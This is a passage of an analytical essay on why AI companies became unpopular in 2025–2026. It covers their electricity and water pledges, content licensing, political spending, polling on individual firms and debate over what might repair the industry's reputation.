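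The seed and food companies made their position worse by resisting labels. They feared that a label would look like a warning, and in 2012 they and their allies spent about $46 million to defeat a labelling proposal in California, which lost narrowly. Vermont introduced labels in 2016. Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared opinion there with the rest of the country and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19% in Vermont after the labels appeared. One small state is limited evidence, but the result resembles Barnett and King's explanation of Responsible Care, in which an industry alarmed people less when it told them what it was doing.

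Nuclear power won back support when GM food did not, likely because people could see how nuclear power would benefit them, especially when energy was expensive. Conduct and corrected facts don't explain the difference. The first GM crops saved farmers time and money, but shoppers noticed no difference in the food's appearance, taste or price. Europeans who rejected GM food were much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where the benefit to patients is obvious. Opponents of data centres also tend to see little benefit for their own towns. An industry in that position may need to offer people something they want before its safety record or its corrections make much difference.

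## What have AI companies tried, and has it worked?

Since late 2025, AI companies have mostly promised the public that other people won't have to pay for their growth. They have pledged to cover the cost of the electricity and water their data centres need, and some have bought licences for news, films and music. They have also published more about what they use, advertised, and put large sums into elections. Meanwhile, opposition to data centres has kept growing.

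### Promises to pay for electricity

In January 2026 President Trump wrote that the companies building data centres must "pay their own way", Latitude Media reported. On 13 January Microsoft published *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), which promises to ask utilities and state regulators for rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres. Microsoft also says it won't ask towns for lower property tax rates, which is a real concession, given that Google gets a 92% discount in The Dalles. But Microsoft can only ask for higher electricity rates, because regulators decide them. It already had a suitable arrangement in Wyoming, so part of the pledge isn't new.

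A week later, OpenAI made a similar promise for Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. The plan in *Stargate Community* (2026) relies largely on deals that OpenAI's partners are making with utilities. In Wisconsin, the developers are to cover all the investment in power equipment through a special rate. In Michigan, the project is to pay for new battery storage at a site in Saline Township, where the developers had sued to overcome the township's refusal of the project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans were unclear.

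Anthropic made broader promises in February. It said it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, and cover the price increases their demand causes until new power stations open. The second promise matters because a data centre can pay its own bill and still raise everyone else's, as happens in PJM's capacity auctions. It is also harder to check, because someone has to estimate what prices would have been without the data centre. Both promises apply only to data centres that Anthropic develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing ones, it says only that it is "exploring further ways" to deal with its effect on prices. Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, so this exception could cover a large share of the electricity it uses.

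On 4 March Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. According to the American Public Power Association, they promised to build, bring or buy enough new power for their needs and to pay for grid upgrades. Bisnow's *Tech Giants Gather At White House* (2026) found no binding commitments and no means of enforcement. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that the work would fall to state and local regulators. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told him that the companies were "making themselves accountable to you", according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026).

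By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed the voluntary pledge. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) quotes Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a Californian consumer group, who said that companies that had signed the pledge were opposing a state bill that would force them to keep it. A company that means to pay anyway should lose little from a law that makes its rivals pay too, though companies can have honest reasons to dislike a particular bill. A US House committee has approved a bill that would make data centres pay for grid upgrades, and dozens of state legislatures and regulators have moved to impose similar rules.

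Keeping a promise about electricity bills can also make another problem worse. At the March signing, xAI promised to develop 1.2 gigawatts of its own power for its supercomputer. xAI got into trouble in Memphis for generating its own power with gas turbines, which reduced its demand on the grid but polluted the air.

### Google's water targets

In June 2026 Google announced five commitments on water. It would replenish more than it consumes by 2030, help modernise local water systems, avoid water cooling where supplies are at high risk, report its use every year and look for alternatives to fresh water. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) noted that none was new. Google had set the replenishment target in 2021, when it promised to replace, on average, 120% of the water its offices and data centres consumed.

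Google has made some progress in replenishing the water it uses. In 2024 it consumed 7.2 billion gallons of fresh water and replenished about 4.5 billion. According to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026), it replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed, which implies consumption of about 9.9 billion. The shortfall therefore shrank from about 2.7 billion gallons to 2.2 billion, even though Google consumed about 37% more water.

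Google could miss the target if that growth continues. It expects its existing projects to replenish over 19 billion gallons a year by 2030, which would be 120% of its consumption if it used 15.8 billion gallons a year. If its consumption kept rising by 37% a year, it would pass that level in 2027. Google could add more projects, and says it is considering over 700 proposals.

A company-wide average also doesn't tell you much about any one town. Google's projects range from finding leaks in Omaha's pipes to replacing culverts for the Apache trout in Arizona, and water saved in Nebraska doesn't refill a reservoir in Oregon. Microsoft's promise is stricter in this respect, because it says it will return more water than it withdraws, and to the same water districts. Its other main target, to cut the *intensity* of its water use by 40% by 2030, is weaker than it sounds, because its total use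 would still rise by 20% if its computing doubled.

| Pledge | What makes it binding | Who checks it | What the company can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, power | Rates that regulators approve | State regulators | Arrangement in Wyoming that predates the pledge |
| OpenAI, power | Partners' agreements with utilities | State regulators | Plans in Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas |
| Anthropic, power | Charges agreed with utilities | Utilities and outside experts | Announcement names no site |
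| White House pledge, power | Nothing | Nobody | Signatures |
| Google, water | Nothing | Google's own reports | 78% of fresh water replenished in 2025 |
| Microsoft, water | Nothing | Microsoft's own reports | Water works in Virginia and Iowa |

Microsoft is spending more than $25 million on infrastructure work in Leesburg, Virginia. Microsoft's *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026) also describes a project in Iowa that includes a municipal water tower in West Des Moines.

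### Licences for creative work

Licensing deals are firmer than any of these pledges because they are contracts that the other side can sue to enforce. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, to use its journalism. The *Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That September the film studio Lionsgate let the AI company Runway train a model on its library. In October 2025 Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, a music generator, and licensed its recordings for a new service.

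These deals show that companies will pay an owner who has a large catalogue and good lawyers. They do little for the freelance illustrators who began the protests, because no single illustrator has a catalogue big enough to sell. Some of the deals ended lawsuits, so they are better evidence for the effect of legal pressure than for the effect of bad publicity.

### The price of disclosure

Google has disclosed the water use of its individual data-centre locations for several years, and Microsoft promised in January to publish figures for each of its American data-centre regions. Disclosure gives critics better numbers, which are sometimes unflattering. Brandt's announcement of Google's results began with clean energy contracts and a 2% fall in the company's operational emissions. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported the same results as an 18% rise in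 greenhouse gases and a 34% rise in water consumption, to 10.9 billion gallons. Both emissions figures were accurate, because operational emissions leave out the supply chain, where emissions grew by a quarter.

A company that publishes its water use therefore risks a bad headline that a more secretive rival avoids. Google's vice-president for infrastructure, Bikash Koley, seems to think secrecy does more damage. He told Axios that "lack of information always breeds distrust", and that people's concerns were legitimate because many developers "are not doing it the right way". Google wants the rest of the industry to adopt its water rules, which makes sense if other firms' conduct is hurting its reputation. But like the early version of Responsible Care in the chemical industry, the rules come with no outside inspector.

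### Advertising and political money

*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Meta spent more than $6 million on folksy advertisements about how data centres help local economies, which ran in eight states and Washington, D.C. The industry has put far more money into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta also set up its own committees for state elections.

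Political spending may win favourable laws, but it also gives people a reason to believe the complaint that the industry has too much political influence. In an April 2026 survey in Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), 34% of respondents chose tech and AI companies when asked to pick up to three industries with too much influence over American politics, second to oil and gas at 40%. In January, 49% of registered voters thought Trump was pursuing a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies, according to a poll in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026). The poll came from Morning Consult and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big tech companies.

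Navigator also found that 65% of people in closely contested congressional districts agreed that AI bosses belong to "a corrupt elite". The full statement also included claims that they sell harmful, addictive products and manipulate politics, so people who agreed with only part of it had no good way to indicate that.

### Did opinion improve?

Opposition to data centres rose fastest while the companies were making their promises. In August 2025, Heatmap found that 42% of respondents opposed having a data centre near their homes. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that opposition reached 51% about six months later, after Meta's advertisements, and 71% three months after that. By then, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had made their pledges, and seven companies had been to the White House.

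That doesn't prove the pledges failed. Opposition might have risen even more without them, and many of the people polled had probably never heard of them. But when the Rainey Center told voters about such a pledge, few thought it was enough. A fairer test would compare how opinion changes in towns where a company has already paid for a new water system or a higher power rate with how it changes in similar towns that have received only promises.

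Changes in national politics seem to have affected public opinion of AI companies more than the companies' promises have. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies, was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026, the gap was 12 points (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll links Republicans' greater trust in AI companies partly to the administration's support for the technology. If half the country judges a company by who is president, the company will struggle to repair its reputation nationally.

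### Can the public tell the companies apart?

AI companies as a group are very unpopular. In July 2026, 23% of people in the districts Navigator Research polled viewed them favourably and 65% unfavourably. That is far worse than the even split on AI itself that Navigator found nationally in October, although the places and months differ. In Britain most people also have a negative view of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling companies do far worse, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*

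Individual companies vary more than those figures suggest. The table combines several kinds of evidence, so the entries in its last column are not all on the same scale. For companies closely identified with one person, that column shows opinion of that person. The awareness figures come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), and the changes in trust come from Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026).

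| Company | Had heard of its AI product, June 2026 | Evidence on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% (ChatGPT) | 68th of 100 companies, Feb–Mar 2026 |
| Google | 83% (Gemini) | Gemini's net trust up 6 points in a year, 2026 |
| Meta | 67% (Meta AI) | Mark Zuckerberg: 31% favourable, 52% unfavourable, Dec 2025 |
| Microsoft | 66% (Copilot) | – |
| Anthropic | 51% (Claude) | 15th of 100 companies, Feb–Mar 2026 |
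| xAI | 51% (Grok) | Net trust down 5.5 points in a year, 2026; Elon Musk: 31% favourable, 56% unfavourable, July 2025 |
| Amazon | – | Jeff Bezos: 26% favourable, 46% unfavourable, Feb 2025 |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft were popular in the 2021 poll that Masley relied on, but that poll predates ChatGPT. Morning Consult found that seven of ten leading AI brands lost net trust over the past year. Gemini was the only one with a notable gain in the United States, and xAI lost the most.

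Anthropic ranks 53 places above OpenAI in the Harris survey, though the two sell similar products. One possible explanation is that Anthropic angered the Trump administration early in 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. But that dispute came to a head in the last days of February, and the survey ran from 13 February to 3 March, so many people had probably answered already.

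The ranking may also overstate Anthropic's reputation, because the Harris Poll asks people to score only companies they know at least somewhat. Nearly everyone has heard of ChatGPT, including people who dislike AI. Those who knew Anthropic well enough to rate it in February were probably more interested in AI than most, and frequent users tend to view AI more favourably. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences in score.

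Some customers reacted to the dispute. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the next day Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often as they had the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps. A one-day jump doesn't show how many people left ChatGPT for good, but these customers were judging the two companies differently for what each had done.

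Most people don't follow the industry closely. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), from May, found that most respondents knew too little about six named AI companies to distinguish them. Good conduct can therefore earn a company credit with customers who pay attention, which is some reason to behave well. It will earn less credit in a town considering a data centre, where a non-disclosure agreement may hide the company's name and the developer may be a different company.

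### What would repair the industry's name?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the public's hostility is "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. He denies that warnings about AI's dangers are the main cause, and rejects the idea of a glossy advertising campaign, in a statement that Willison reproduced on 16 August in *5 posts tagged “ai-backlash”* (2026). He says people now hear the promise that AI will cure cancer as a cliché, and mostly a deceptive one. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he writes. He accepts that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, is that they have not yet delivered the great benefits they promised.

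Nuclear power's recovery supports Amodei, since Americans warmed to it when they could see what it would do for them. But decades-old distrust can't by itself explain why opposition to data centres rose 29 points in nine months. Many people already find chatbots useful but don't think better of the industry as a result. They may not expect to share in the larger benefits. Bove reports that 59% in Milltown's poll objected that the gains from AI would go to companies and not to people like them, an objection that a cure few could afford would not resolve.

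Paul Argenti, a Dartmouth professor who studies corporate reputation, blames poor communication. In Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*, he says that "tech people have never been great communicators" and that the first company to master communication will win. He thinks Google and Microsoft are better at it than the AI labs. Gemini's gain in trust fits his view, but Google also offers Gemini through its search engine and phones, and familiarity may have helped as much as skilful advertising. *AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash* (2026), a column on the conservative site The Daily Signal, blames the companies for staying silent. But they have spoken up, and opposition kept rising despite Meta's advertisements and the White House ceremony. In experiments, messages about AI and energy changed people's beliefs much more than their support for policies.

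Others blame the companies' own warnings. When Amodei repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis", Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "fear-based marketing" and said such gloom had not helped. Axios also says executives' predictions about jobs are feeding public apprehension. This is plausible, since people have little reason to welcome a product whose makers expect it to put them out of work. Gizmodo notes that Altman has since softened his own predictions about jobs, but data centres have not become more popular.

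Anthropic's high ranking doesn't fit this theory easily, because Amodei gives gloomier warnings than any other major AI boss. But a warning could harm the whole industry while making the person who gives it look honest. If so, Anthropic gets the credit for his candour and its rivals share the damage, much as an accident at one chemical company once hurt the reputation of the others.

Nilay Patel, who edits the technology site The Verge, argues that people in the software business want to automate everything and that ordinary people don't. Apple, Google and Amazon have spent over a decade trying to interest the public in automated homes, with little success. Patel thinks people dislike AI for what it is, and he doubts that the industry can fix this by winning trust or changing its message. Many people choose to use chatbots, which is evidence against his view, but weaker evidence than it seems,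 because some may feel they have to. A 20-year-old student in North Carolina told researchers that she felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if it conflicted with her ethics.

These explanations lead to different recommendations, some of which companies could test. If Amodei is right, opinion should improve first among people who have gained something they value, such as patients treated with a drug AI helped discover. If Argenti is right, a good campaign should improve opinion even when nothing else has changed.

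### What unpopularity has cost

The backlash has hurt AI companies most clearly in construction. By CNBC's count, opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centres worth over $150 billion in 2025, and Data Center Watch's figure for the first three months of 2026 was nearly as large. Those sums are planned spending rather than losses, since a delayed project may still go ahead and a blocked one may move. Opposition has made building slower and less certain, but it has not stopped the boom. The biggest American tech companies plan to spend a record $725 billion this year, most of it on data centres.

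Voters have rejected data centres and punished politicians over them. In Missouri they removed half a city council over a $6 billion data centre, which was then blocked. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres by 86% to 14%. Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The industry's defeats in November's local ballot measures will make other officials more cautious.

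Public concern about AI has not stopped people from using it or businesses from buying it. Navigator Research found in December 2025 that 77% of Americans used AI and 49% used it at least weekly, even though 70% were concerned about its growing use. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to its filing with the securities regulator. Businesses buy most of what Anthropic sells, and they care more about whether a model does the job than about what the public thinks of the industry.

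In spring 2026 Axios suggested that AI companies might regret neglecting the public once they sold shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The stock fell below its offer price within a week but was about 45% above it by 4 December. The industry's unpopularity did not keep investors away, but Anthropic is the best regarded of the main AI labs, at least in the Harris ranking, so it is a poor test of how much a bad reputation hurts a company.

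Legislation may later cost AI companies more. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half of the largest AI companies into public ownership, and Bove reports that politicians as far apart as Sanders and Trump have supported some kind of fund to share AI's profits with the public. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, so they evidently did not expect to lose half of the company.
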